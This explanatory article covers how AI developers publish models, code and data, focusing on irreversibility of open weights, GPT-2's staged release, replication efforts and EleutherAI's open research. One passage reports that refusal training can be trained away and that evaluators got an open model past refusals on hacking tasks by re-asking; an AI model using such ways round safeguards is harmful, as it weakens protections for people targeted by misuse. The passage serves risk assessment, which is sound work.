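# Publishing unfinished AI models, code and research: early open release and staged release

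## What can be published before AI work is finished, and what timing changes

Groups that build or study artificial intelligence have to decide what to publish before their work is finished, and when. A large language model takes months to build. Training adjusts the model's weights, an enormous set of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Meanwhile, the developers write code, collect data, debate designs, keep logs and save copies of the partly trained model. They can publish any of this as they produce it, wait until the model is finished, or keep it private.

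Most developers of open models work in private and publish only the finished model, a pattern known as develop-then-release. A smaller number practise open development, publishing their plans, failures and training records online as they work. Developers who worry about misuse can also choose staged release, starting with smaller models or a limited group of users and checking for harm before releasing more. Early publication attracts people who spot mistakes and lets others reproduce the work. Waiting leaves time for tests, which matter most when publication is irreversible.

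### What an outsider gets, and what the publisher can take back

An artifact is any product of AI research that a group can publish separately. Artifacts differ in how much they let outsiders do, and even more in whether the publisher can withdraw them after release.

| Artifact | What an outsider can do with it | What the publisher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion and plans | Object to a design before anyone spends computing time on it; offer help | Correct a mistake in the same place, though readers keep the ideas |
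| Research notes | Check the reasoning; avoid repeating a failed experiment | Post a better version |
| Code | Run it, find bugs, reuse it | Ship a fix, which reaches everyone who updates |
| Data | Look for errors or private information; train other models | Delete its own copy, but not other people's |
| Training logs | See where a run went wrong and what the developers did about it | Correct or annotate them |
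| Checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) | Study how abilities develop; continue the training | Very little after the first download |
| Access through a controlled service | Put questions to the model, sometimes adapt it | Add filters, ban users, shut the service down |
| Final weights | Run the model privately, alter it, pass it on | Very little after the first download |

Publishing a plan is useful mainly before the results are known. A group that posts a prediction before running its experiment, a practice called preregistration, lets outsiders check that nobody fitted the prediction to the result.

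Published training data is hard to take back once others have used it. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed a developer at BAAI, a Chinese research institute that had published a collection of training examples called Infinity Instruct. Within three months, outside developers had used it to refine more than 130 models. If the collection had contained private information, deleting it would not have changed those models. But publishing data also helps outsiders find problems the developers missed. Two outside researchers showed that certain odd fragments of text cause repeatable failures in language models, apparently because the models had barely seen those fragments in training. That explanation is much easier to check when the full training data is public. A developer at Ai2, an American non-profit that publishes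 its data, told Linåker and colleagues that the finding had improved Ai2's own models.

Weights are the hard case because publishing them cannot be undone. A developer who runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, and withdraw the model if things go badly. The developer permanently loses these powers once the weights are public, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls this the "irreversibility dilemma". A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after publication, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone may download, refused some of AISI's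 hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals without retraining the model, by asking again a few times.

This permanence is also one reason users like open weights. AISI lists it among the benefits, because a hospital or laboratory that builds on downloaded weights has a model that no provider can change or retire. It also doesn't have to send its data to anyone. Some safety research is impossible without the weights.

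A checkpoint is a set of weights like any other. One from early in training may be useless as a product, but one from the final week is close to the finished model. Labeling a checkpoint "experimental" does not limit what people do with it after downloading it.

Restricted access, where selected people use a model through a service without receiving its weights, can be reversed, unlike publishing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes one case where it worked and one where it failed. Meta took down a public demonstration of its Galactica language model within three days, after users pointed out risks such as disinformation. Stability AI first released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which shows that a staged release depends on keeping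 the weights secure until the later stages.

Publishing an artifact does not enable everyone to use it immediately. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release from access, by which they mean the money, hardware, skill and documentation needed to use what has been released. They calculated that running even a compressed version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines took at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. This slows down both academics and criminals. It is a weak safeguard, though, because people can rent the hardware, and smaller models distilled from large ones can run on a personal computer. AISI estimated that one long simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at advertised prices.

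### "Release early, release often"

The argument for publishing unfinished work comes largely from open-source software. In his essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain why the Linux operating system worked at all. He had assumed that large programs had to be built like cathedrals, by a few experts in seclusion, with a new version every six months or less often so that users met few bugs. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, did the opposite, and around 1991 he sometimes released a new version of the system's core more than once a day. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond made this into a rule: "Release early. Release often. And listen to your customers."

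Raymond's explanation is that many people can look for bugs at the same time. Each user puts different demands on the program, so a larger group is likelier to include someone to whom a particular bug is obvious. Bug-hunters have to talk to a coordinator but hardly to one another, so adding more of them creates little extra coordination work. Frequent releases spread each fix quickly, which keeps others from working on the same bug, and they limit the harm from a bad version because a better one soon replaces it. Raymond summarized the idea as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Torvalds added a correction, that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder. Raymond's evidence was Linux and a mail program of his own that he ran the same way as a test. The essay explains these two successes well but does not prove a general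 law.

Much of this also applies to AI research, where code, notes and test suites improve in the same way. For instance, Ai2's developers found a fault in how PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for AI, shuffled numbers, and reported it to PyTorch's maintainers.

For models, the analogy holds for finding flaws but mostly not for fixing them. A crowd found flaws in Galactica, but fixing a model requires training it further, which takes scarce skills and expensive machines, whereas a volunteer can correct a line of text. A developer at SpeakLeash, the Polish foundation behind the Bielik models, told Linåker and colleagues that having 300 people involved in training would be "very unoptimized".

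The analogy with software fails altogether when it comes to correcting a bad release. Users install a software fix because they want the bug gone. Someone who wants a model for the harmful thing it can do has no reason to switch to a safer version, and the old weights still work, so the bad release stays in circulation however good the next one is. Raymond's rule therefore suits artifacts whose faults mainly hurt their users, because those users will update.

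### A range of release methods, and five questions

Solaiman looked at systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and laid out six levels of release, although arguments about publication often treat a model as either open or closed. At the first level, fully closed, nobody outside the developer can use the system, and outsiders may not know it exists. Google's image generator Imagen was publicly known, but outsiders couldn't use it. The second level is gradual or staged release, and the standard example is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months. The third is hosted access, where people type into a web page or chat window, as with Midjourney. The fourth is access through a programming interface, which lets researchers run systematic tests while the developer can still see who is doing what. At the fifth level, downloadable, the weights are available, but other parts, such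 as the training data, may not be. The sixth is fully open release, as with the BLOOM language model, where all parts are available to outsiders.

More open releases let outsiders audit and study a system more fully, but leave the developer with less control over its use. Even a partial release can reveal more than the developer intends. For example, outsiders used an evaluation tool from EleutherAI, a research collective, to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the programming interface alone.

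Solaiman also sorts what a developer can release into the model itself, material for analysing its risks (test results, documentation of the data) and material for replicating it (training code, settings, measurements from the run). These categories overlap because replicating a model requires its training data, which auditors also examine for bias. The sorting is useful because a developer can restrict one kind of material while sharing another, for example by publishing every safety test but withholding the weights. The six levels of release are slightly inconsistent, since five describe what people can do at a given moment, while staged release describes a change over time. A staged release may pass through several of the other levels, as with GPT-2, which eventually became available to download.

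Timing gets a place of its own in an earlier scheme. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, started from a contradiction in the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI. One of its principles holds that AI research should stay open to all, and another that restricting publication is prudent when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. They did not try to settle when to publish. They proposed five questions that a research community would have to answer first:

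1. What options are there for releasing research?
2. Under what circumstances should a group use each of them?
3. What process should govern the choice?
4. Who should take part in it?
5. Who should manage all this, and pay for it?

The first question has three parts: what is released (content), when (timing) and to whom (distribution). A group can keep one of these fixed and vary another. For example, it could send full weights to ten trusted laboratories today and a written summary to everyone.

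Whittlestone and Ovadya also suggested why researchers talk past each other about publication. Some worry most about misuse, others about a few rich companies controlling the technology. They also disagree about whether holding back works, given that another group may soon publish the same thing, and about whether much more dangerous systems are coming, which would make it worth practising restraint on harmless ones. The disagreement about whether holding back works bears most directly on timing. Even if publication is inevitable, a delay can be worthwhile provided somebody uses it to build defences. Computer security has worked this way for years, with whoever finds a flaw telling the software's maker first and the public later.

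### What developers do, and what researchers say they want

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM and several volunteer efforts. Earlier research had observed that most open models are developed first and released afterwards, and the interviews support this. Outsiders contributed little to Llama or SmolLM before release, but afterwards people everywhere adapted the models, tested them and built on them. Linåker and colleagues use Raymond's terms to describe the change, saying that a project tends to be a cathedral until the model is released and closer to a bazaar afterwards.

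Some developers share unfinished models with selected users before publishing them. While Hugging Face was still refining SmolLM, it gave an intermediate checkpoint to some startups, which tested it so that the team could decide whether to add abilities before the final version. AI Singapore, which builds models for Southeast Asian languages, gives partners early access in return for feedback. This gets a developer some of the outside scrutiny Raymond describes without a public download, but only from people it already knows.

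Developers said they worked in private because of competition (one at Ai2 said that the field treats training methods as "a very closely guarded secret"), scarce expertise, and computing budgets that force a team to fix its plans early. Apart from copyright and data licensing, safety and responsible practice rarely came up in the interviews, which the researchers themselves call striking. A long private phase is therefore not evidence that developers used the time to look for harm. The sample leans towards well-known, successful projects and leaves out newer experiments such as Marin, a large model whose developers train it in public view.

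*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey sent to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17 per cent) answered at least part of it. Of the respondents, 59 per cent agreed (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat) that research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a strong norm of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing before work is published.

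The same people mostly favoured sharing, but not sharing everything. While 84 per cent said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent said so of the trained model. The question did not ask for reasons, and respondents may have been thinking of whether release could be reversed, or of cost or commercial value. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and people in industry. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to be academics, and all of them answered in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the figures are a poor guide to opinion now. Support for review also does not imply support for delay, because a group can discuss a release and publish it on the same day.

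### A simple test for waiting

The following rule is an illustration, with invented numbers, of how reversibility and timing fit together. Waiting pays when

chance that waiting changes the decision × harm avoided if it does > benefit lost by waiting.

Suppose a group has finished a model and could spend a month testing it before publishing the weights. The group estimates a 5 per cent chance that the tests will find something serious enough to change the release, in which case the change would avoid 1,000 units of harm. A month's delay would deprive users and researchers of 30 units of benefit, measured on the same scale. Testing would avoid an expected 50 units of harm (0.05 × 1,000), which is more than the 30 units lost, so the group should wait. After that month the obvious tests are done, and a second month has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of changing the release. The expected harm avoided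 is then only 10 units, so the group should publish.

If the group instead offers the model through its own service, it can shut the service within a week if something goes wrong, so waiting avoids only a week's worth of harm, say 40 units. The left side drops to 2, so the group should open the service at once. This is roughly the reasoning behind giving people access first and weights later. For training logs, the possible harm is usually smaller still. If the group plans no tests and would learn nothing from the delay, the chance is zero, so the rule never favours waiting, however dangerous the model is.

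Only the harm that this release adds counts. If a comparable model is already available for download, holding back a second one prevents much less harm, perhaps 200 units instead of 1,000, and the month of testing is no longer worthwhile. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk, and it is central to the cases of gpt-oss and Inkling, whose developers tested them before publishing their weights.

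The rule leaves out what other people do during the wait. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI treats that gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix weaknesses before models with similar abilities are available without safeguards. Waiting can therefore reduce harm even when it doesn't change the decision to publish, though it would still give defenders only months. A fuller version of the rule would add this reduction in harm to its left side.

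None of these quantities is easy to estimate, and the harm is the hardest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice policymakers face when they must act before there is strong evidence. If they move early they may impose pointless restrictions, and if they wait they risk serious damage. A developer choosing a release date faces much the same dilemma, but also loses users and credit by delaying, while most of the harm would fall on strangers. This is a good reason to take the fourth of Whittlestone and Ovadya's questions, who should take part in the decision, as seriously as the first.

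## GPT-2, released in four sizes over nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening in coherent prose for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It could also summarize, translate and answer questions a little, although OpenAI hadn't trained it for those tasks.

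That day OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a version of the model about 8 per cent of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, such as misleading news articles, phishing messages and posts impersonating others.

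OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some outside researchers could reproduce the model. Withholding the weights would only limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss what such systems might do. OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but did not promise to publish anything more.

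### The four releases

The plan to publish GPT-2 in steps came in May. MIT Technology Review described it as a revision of OpenAI's original stance, so the four releases did not follow a timetable set in February.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside | OpenAI's reason for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text | Researchers could experiment without the full model's potential for misuse |
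| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, part of the training data, a first detection tool | Much less risk than the full model, and many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models, a technical report | The next step after research with partners, and a chance to watch how people used it |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detection model, a note on the model's biases | Better detection of GPT-2's text, little gain in credibility over the August model, no strong evidence of misuse |

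(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The table uses its later figures.)

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human effort that took, how soon others might publish their own version, and how much demand there was for good uses. It said it was still unsure about some of these factors. Outside developers soon found uses for the smaller models. One made a website where anyone could try GPT-2, and another built a tool that completes lines of computer code.

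OpenAI published about 250,000 text samples for each model at each setting so that outsiders could study the larger models' writing and try to detect it without having the weights.

In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model "in a few months", unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind.

### What OpenAI and its partners tested

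Four research organizations studied the two largest models before the full one was public. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect GPT-2's writing after someone fine-tuned the model (trained it further on texts they chose).

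In the first Cornell result, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from the model's output to imitate a disinformation operation. The study therefore measured what a person could do with GPT-2, and provides less evidence about spam generated without human selection. In the post announcing the 774-million-parameter release, OpenAI wrote that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

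Cornell then compared how credible readers found text from three of the sizes. Text from the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07 out of 10, text from the next size up 6.72, and text from the full model 6.91. The last increase in size added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the one before. OpenAI gave this small gain as a reason for releasing the full model.

This is a sensible early measurement of marginal risk, but the baseline was a model that OpenAI itself had published in August. Each stage of a staged release becomes the baseline for the next, so increases in risk that each look small could add up to a large one. The developer therefore also needs to compare the final model with what was public before the first stage.

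The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each, which showed that the misuse was possible. It is harder to say whether they would help an extremist group that already has people to write its propaganda. That depends on how much the group gains from producing more of it.

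OpenAI trained its own detector, a separate model that tried to tell GPT-2's text from the web pages in the training data. It caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy. At 95 per cent, most of the posts a detector flags can be false alarms. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It flags 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts are human. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it flags 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones.

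Detecting generated text gave OpenAI a reason to publish the full model as well as a reason to wait. Text from larger models was harder to identify, but detectors trained on it became more accurate and more robust, so people building defences had a use for the full model. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the detector also helped anyone who wanted to check that their text would evade it.

None of these findings changed the schedule, as far as OpenAI reported. In its announcements, OpenAI named no credibility score, detection rate or kind of misuse that would have stopped the next release. Without such a threshold, outsiders could not tell whether the tests could have changed the decision, or whether OpenAI would have interpreted almost any result as compatible with going ahead. OpenAI could have settled this with little effort by publishing a threshold before testing.

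### Two attempts to copy the full model

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several other developers also withheld larger models. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI at first withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar model. AI21 Labs, a startup, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched what was already public.

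In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* put the effort at about 200 hours of work and 600 to 800 euros. A Google programme for researchers provided the expensive part, the computing for training, for free. He had already published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's May release.

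Leahy talked with OpenAI staff for an hour, but they did not persuade him to keep his model private. He decided to do so after talking with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Leahy concluded that GPT-2 itself mattered less than the habits researchers formed around it. He believed that someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and that by then it had to be normal for developers to delay a release over safety concerns without other people overriding them.

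In an *Addendum*, Leahy reported that his copy also performed poorly, scoring 109.47 on a standard test of word prediction, compared with GPT-2's 8.63 (lower is better). He thought it was probably weaker at writing than the smallest model OpenAI had published. He had matched OpenAI's hardware and followed its paper as closely as he could, but small differences in the training setup had ruined the result. He still withheld the weights, partly because someone might save computing time by using them as a starting point for a better model, and partly because publishing them would have undercut his argument.

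Leahy's failure is some evidence that withholding the training code worked. He was a capable student with plenty of computing power, but the details missing from OpenAI's paper were enough to keep him from reproducing GPT-2, at least on his first try.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, also had no experience with language models. Between OpenAI's August and November releases, they and two colleagues still published a working 1.5-billion-parameter replication, including the weights. It performed about as well as GPT-2 on most of the texts they tried. The students had to guess at fewer details than Leahy because they adapted the code for Grover, which was available even though its developers had been cautious with the weights. Keeping one group's training code private achieves little once another group shares code for nearly the same model. *OpenGPT-2*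 estimated the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google had again provided.

Gokaslan and colleagues said they published because so many people could replicate GPT-2 that delay offered little protection, and because large language models were the best available tool for detecting text from other language models. They had to build their own version of the withheld training data, which they published as OpenWebText. According to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading the dataset close to 500,000 times a month four years later.

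From then on, anyone could download a model of GPT-2's full size and roughly its ability. OpenAI still waited until November to release the full model, by which time others had released larger models too. It said it had kept to its plan in order to give the AI community a "test case" of a complete staged release. Keeping the weights private for those last weeks could have prevented very little additional harm, so the case for waiting rested almost entirely on the value of practicing a staged release.

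### How the most optimistic group decides for everyone

Leahy and the Brown team faced much the same choice and made opposite decisions, but the public would get the model if either of them published it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg had described this problem three years earlier in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their account, several groups can each take a step that affects everybody. All of them want what is best for everybody, and each acts if it thinks the step would do more good than harm. A harmful step will therefore be taken if even one group wrongly thinks it would do more good than harm. The most optimistic group decides for all the others, and it is likely to be more optimistic when there are more groups.

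In the mathematical version, the step has a true value V\*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each group's estimate is V\* plus a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of that error, meaning that F(x) is the chance of an error no larger than x. A single group wrongly approves a harmful step with probability

p = 1 − F(−V\*).

If N groups judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

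P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten groups have each trained a model that nobody should publish, and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing it by mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With five groups it is 41 per cent. To reduce the combined risk for ten groups to 10 per cent, each group would have to cut its own chance of a mistake to about 1 per cent.

People's errors in this model are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, so no one is reckless or even biased. Bostrom and colleagues compare the situation to an auction, where the winner tends to overpay because the highest bid usually comes from whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

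Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes reluctant enough to act alone that the effect is cancelled. One way is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. A group that cannot do this can still ask what it should believe if every other group had considered publishing and decided against it. In one version of the model, a group should go ahead if it is the only one deciding and its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but if there are four groups, each should require an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero.

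The 65 per cent figure depends heavily on the groups making mistakes independently, but AI researchers read the same papers and often share assumptions. If all ten groups would make the same mistake in the same circumstances, the chance of a wrong release is 10 per cent, the same as for one group. For real groups, the chance is somewhere between 10 and 65 per cent.

People deciding whether to publish also influence one another, which can help or hurt. Leahy announced his plan, invited objections and changed his mind, much as Bostrom and colleagues would recommend. The Brown team treated the ease of replication as a reason to publish. That is reasonable for one group, but if every group argues this way, the expectation that someone will publish is enough to make it happen. Bostrom and colleagues' model also leaves out self-interest, such as a student's or company's desire for credit for being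 first.

Sharing evidence is also hard when the evidence is an unreleased product. OpenAI reported that talking with other developers meant discussing proprietary systems candidly, and that it was often unclear whom to approach. Gokaslan and colleagues tried several times, without success, to ask GPT-2's developers about missing details.

The unilateralist's curse is only a problem if publishing is a mistake. If publishing GPT-2 was a good idea, the Brown students helped everyone by not waiting. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any single party can block something beneficial. Giving every group a veto over publication would therefore lead to too few releases instead of too many.

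### Was the delay worth it?

The most common complaint in the press and on Twitter was that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for publicity. Saying that a model is too risky to publish attracts attention, and nobody outside the company can rule that motive out. But OpenAI had written in its charter nearly a year earlier that safety concerns would reduce its traditional publishing, so the decision was at least consistent with an existing policy. Even if OpenAI did want the publicity, the delay could still have been justified.

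The complaint about independent evaluation is stronger. In February, outsiders judging the full model had to rely mainly on OpenAI's test scores and hand-picked text samples. Later, they could study the full model only if OpenAI accepted them as partners, or if they had the equivalent of $50,000 to train their own. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published on the AI teaching site fast.ai the day after the announcement, argued that a proper analysis of misuse needs people from several disciplines and a knowledge of the history of related fields. Such an analysis was much harder for outsiders to do while the model was private. The post made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model.

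By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no working code, instructions or cases of misuse. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because OpenAI had not yet released the most capable model when it looked, and text that detectors often miss is hard to find. OpenAI also said that it could not be aware of every threat.

Later developments made the original alarm look more out of proportion. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch now cost around $20. Much larger models were also available to download. Willison was commenting on an essay by Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI during the release. Clark wrote that someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when. According to Willison, Clark considered this a serious problem for anyone who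 uses imagined future risks to justify present policy, but he still supported OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI's effects more systematically.

Defenders of the delay could support it without believing GPT-2 was very dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could only progress sustainably if developers considered how people might misuse what they released. On this view, GPT-2 was a good model to practice on because it was fairly harmless. EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* rejects the premise, arguing that limiting access does not fix society's underlying vulnerability to misinformation.

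Rehearsal is a convincing reason to try staged release once. The delay held researchers back only modestly, since they had a usable small model from the first day and the full one within nine months. OpenAI also gained a legal agreement for sharing unreleased models and some experience of working with outside testers. But it only practised going ahead with a release. It never had to stop one, explain to partners why it was stopping, or decide what to do when a competitor published first and the danger was real. The false alarm may also lead people who remember GPT-2 to take the next warning less seriously.

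Solaiman found that closed and limited access became more common for language models after GPT-2, especially for powerful ones from large companies. This may be partly due to caution, and partly because more companies could build such models and had a commercial reason not to release them.

OpenAI chose its own testers throughout, which is the easiest part of the procedure to improve. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering, and a board could remove that pressure. For GPT-2, it could have given early access to the critics who most doubted OpenAI's account of the risk. It would have had no authority over the Brown students, who trained their own copy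 and could publish it without permission.

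## EleutherAI, where research is discussed in public from the start

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, its next model after GPT-2, through a programming interface and kept the weights. In July 2020, a year after Connor Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, he, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to copy GPT-3 and give the weights to everyone. They soon named the group EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI admitted that its members had not expected to get very far.

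EleutherAI published two GPT-Neo models in March 2021 and the larger GPT-J a few months later. GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion parameters, followed in February 2022 and was then the largest language model of its type with public weights. EleutherAI was unusual among groups that publish finished models because it also held the discussions that led to them in public.

### From an idea to an announcement

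*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper by five members for a workshop on research collaboration, describes how the group does research in public. Anyone can join the group's chat server, and there is no formal membership. Some channels are for general discussion and others are for individual projects. Newcomers can immediately read all of them except a few private channels for administration and moderation. Members do nearly everything in writing instead of on calls, so people in different time zones can take part and newcomers can search past discussions.

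A project usually starts when a member reads a new paper or notices a question that an earlier project left open. That member often runs the first experiments alone, then recruits volunteers. Once the plan is definite enough, they can ask for time on the group's shared computers and open a channel for the project. People who come across the channel sometimes stay to help. When the project is finished, someone announces it to the whole server.

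While training GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI members also made the run's live charts public without telling anyone, to see who would notice. According to EleutherAI's second history, the first to notice was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan, and the rest of the board took more than a week to catch on.

### Benefits, and how well the evidence supports them

The 2022 paper is a self-report by people who liked working this way. It has no comparison group and hardly any numbers, so its claims need checking against other evidence about EleutherAI.

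Phang and colleagues said that the server's informal tone made people more willing to share negative results, which researchers often leave out of papers. They gave no examples, but EleutherAI's researchers have also been fairly open about mistakes in their formal papers. In *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), Black, Biderman and colleagues reported that an oversight in their code gave the model two separate normalization steps instead of the shared one they intended. They noticed too late to restart training, although later small experiments suggested that the mistake made no difference.

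The claim about quick recruitment has better support. Phang and colleagues had seen people with little background in computer science lead research projects within weeks. Laurence Golding, a web developer, fits this description. He found the server through a Reddit post, spent the next month collecting and processing data, and later became a co-author of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. Still, EleutherAI's histories mostly quote people who stayed, and nobody counted those who visited and left.

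Members of the server could also turn an idea into a working tool quickly. On 19 July 2021 OpenAI published a set of image generators. It considered the release acceptable because, by its own assessment, they could only draw the categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Six days later an EleutherAI member known as RiversHaveWings had combined them with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description, so that people could generate images from written requests. This was good for EleutherAI's artists, but it also shows that a developer can test a model carefully before release and still miss what people will do by combining it with something else.

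The evidence is weakest for the claim that outsiders caught errors. Phang and colleagues repeated Raymond's line about eyeballs and bugs, but did not name a bug that an outsider had found. EleutherAI did describe one error in detail, which got out because it published too soon. The blog post announcing GPT-NeoX-20B reported that the model did worse on standard tests than a smaller public model, FairSeq 13B. A bug in the code for merging the model's pieces had lowered its scores. Without the bug, GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq 13B on 22 of 32 tests and worse on four. EleutherAI found the bug itself, but people kept asking about the disappointing results long afterwards.

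### Volunteers leave, and ideas get away

Phang and colleagues reported, fairly mildly, that volunteers lost interest, finished work late or never delivered it. They also said that EleutherAI had succeeded beyond its early members' wildest expectations. According to EleutherAI's much blunter second history, several leaders left after the February 2022 release to join other employers or start their own organizations. The remaining members followed the activity elsewhere, which left the server even quieter, and some wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, whose staff mark every internal project as secret, private or public. This crisis is the best-supported of the drawbacks, because an organization has little reason to exaggerate one like it.

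Discussing research in public also risks scooping, where someone else publishes an idea first. A rival can read about an idea on a public server before the people who had it have tested it, and a company with more computers can finish the experiment sooner. Phang and colleagues called this a significant concern but described no cases, so it is hard to know how often it happened. To protect their claims, members cited their own tweets in papers and wrote blog posts about findings they did not write up formally.

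A dated public message can prove who had an idea first, but it is much less useful for getting credit, because other researchers mostly look for earlier work in papers. EleutherAI could be slow to write papers. Its members developed VQGAN-CLIP, a popular method for making images from text, in spring 2021 but only wrote the paper the following year, long after people had started using the method. Phang and colleagues considered scooping, where another group publishes an idea first, an acceptable sacrifice. A doctoral student who loses a thesis chapter this way may reasonably disagree. The sacrifice was probably easier for EleutherAI than it would be for a university laboratory, because many early members were software engineers and hobbyists whose careers did not depend on publications.

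Phang and colleagues said the group thought seriously about whether to release major artifacts, but could not check every discussion for dangerous content in the same way because its research was open. It relied on members to be responsible. They reported no harmful leak, but one would be hard to detect because a reader can take an idea from a public channel without leaving a trace. Moderators could have approved each message before it appeared, but the server would have lost most of the speed that made it attractive.

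Other open groups kept a private space for unfinished work. BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM and published its training logs, held its discussions on an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, which publishes large image datasets, had a public Discord server but used private threads heavily. It also did much of its research on a second, private server until the work was ready for the public. EleutherAI therefore called itself the only major laboratory working mainly in public.

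Linåker and colleagues, by contrast, group EleutherAI with BigScience and Marin as community-led exceptions to the pattern of developing a model first and releasing it afterwards. The two descriptions are compatible, because Linåker and colleagues were interested in who helps build a model before its release, and Phang and colleagues in who can watch. BigScience let invited volunteers help but did not let strangers watch. This reduced outside scrutiny during development, but it also gave participants somewhere to discuss a possible hazard without publishing it.

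### The case for publishing the weights

EleutherAI gave its reasons for publishing models in *Why release a large language model*, and Black and colleagues expanded on those reasons in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper.

The best of these reasons is that outsiders need model weights to do important safety research. They need to see inside a model to study how it works, and some abilities appear only in larger models. Black and colleagues listed seven studies that earlier public models had made possible, including work on how models memorize their training data and repeat human falsehoods. Researchers showed less interest in unfinished models, at least at first. EleutherAI offered partly trained checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by the time of its second history.

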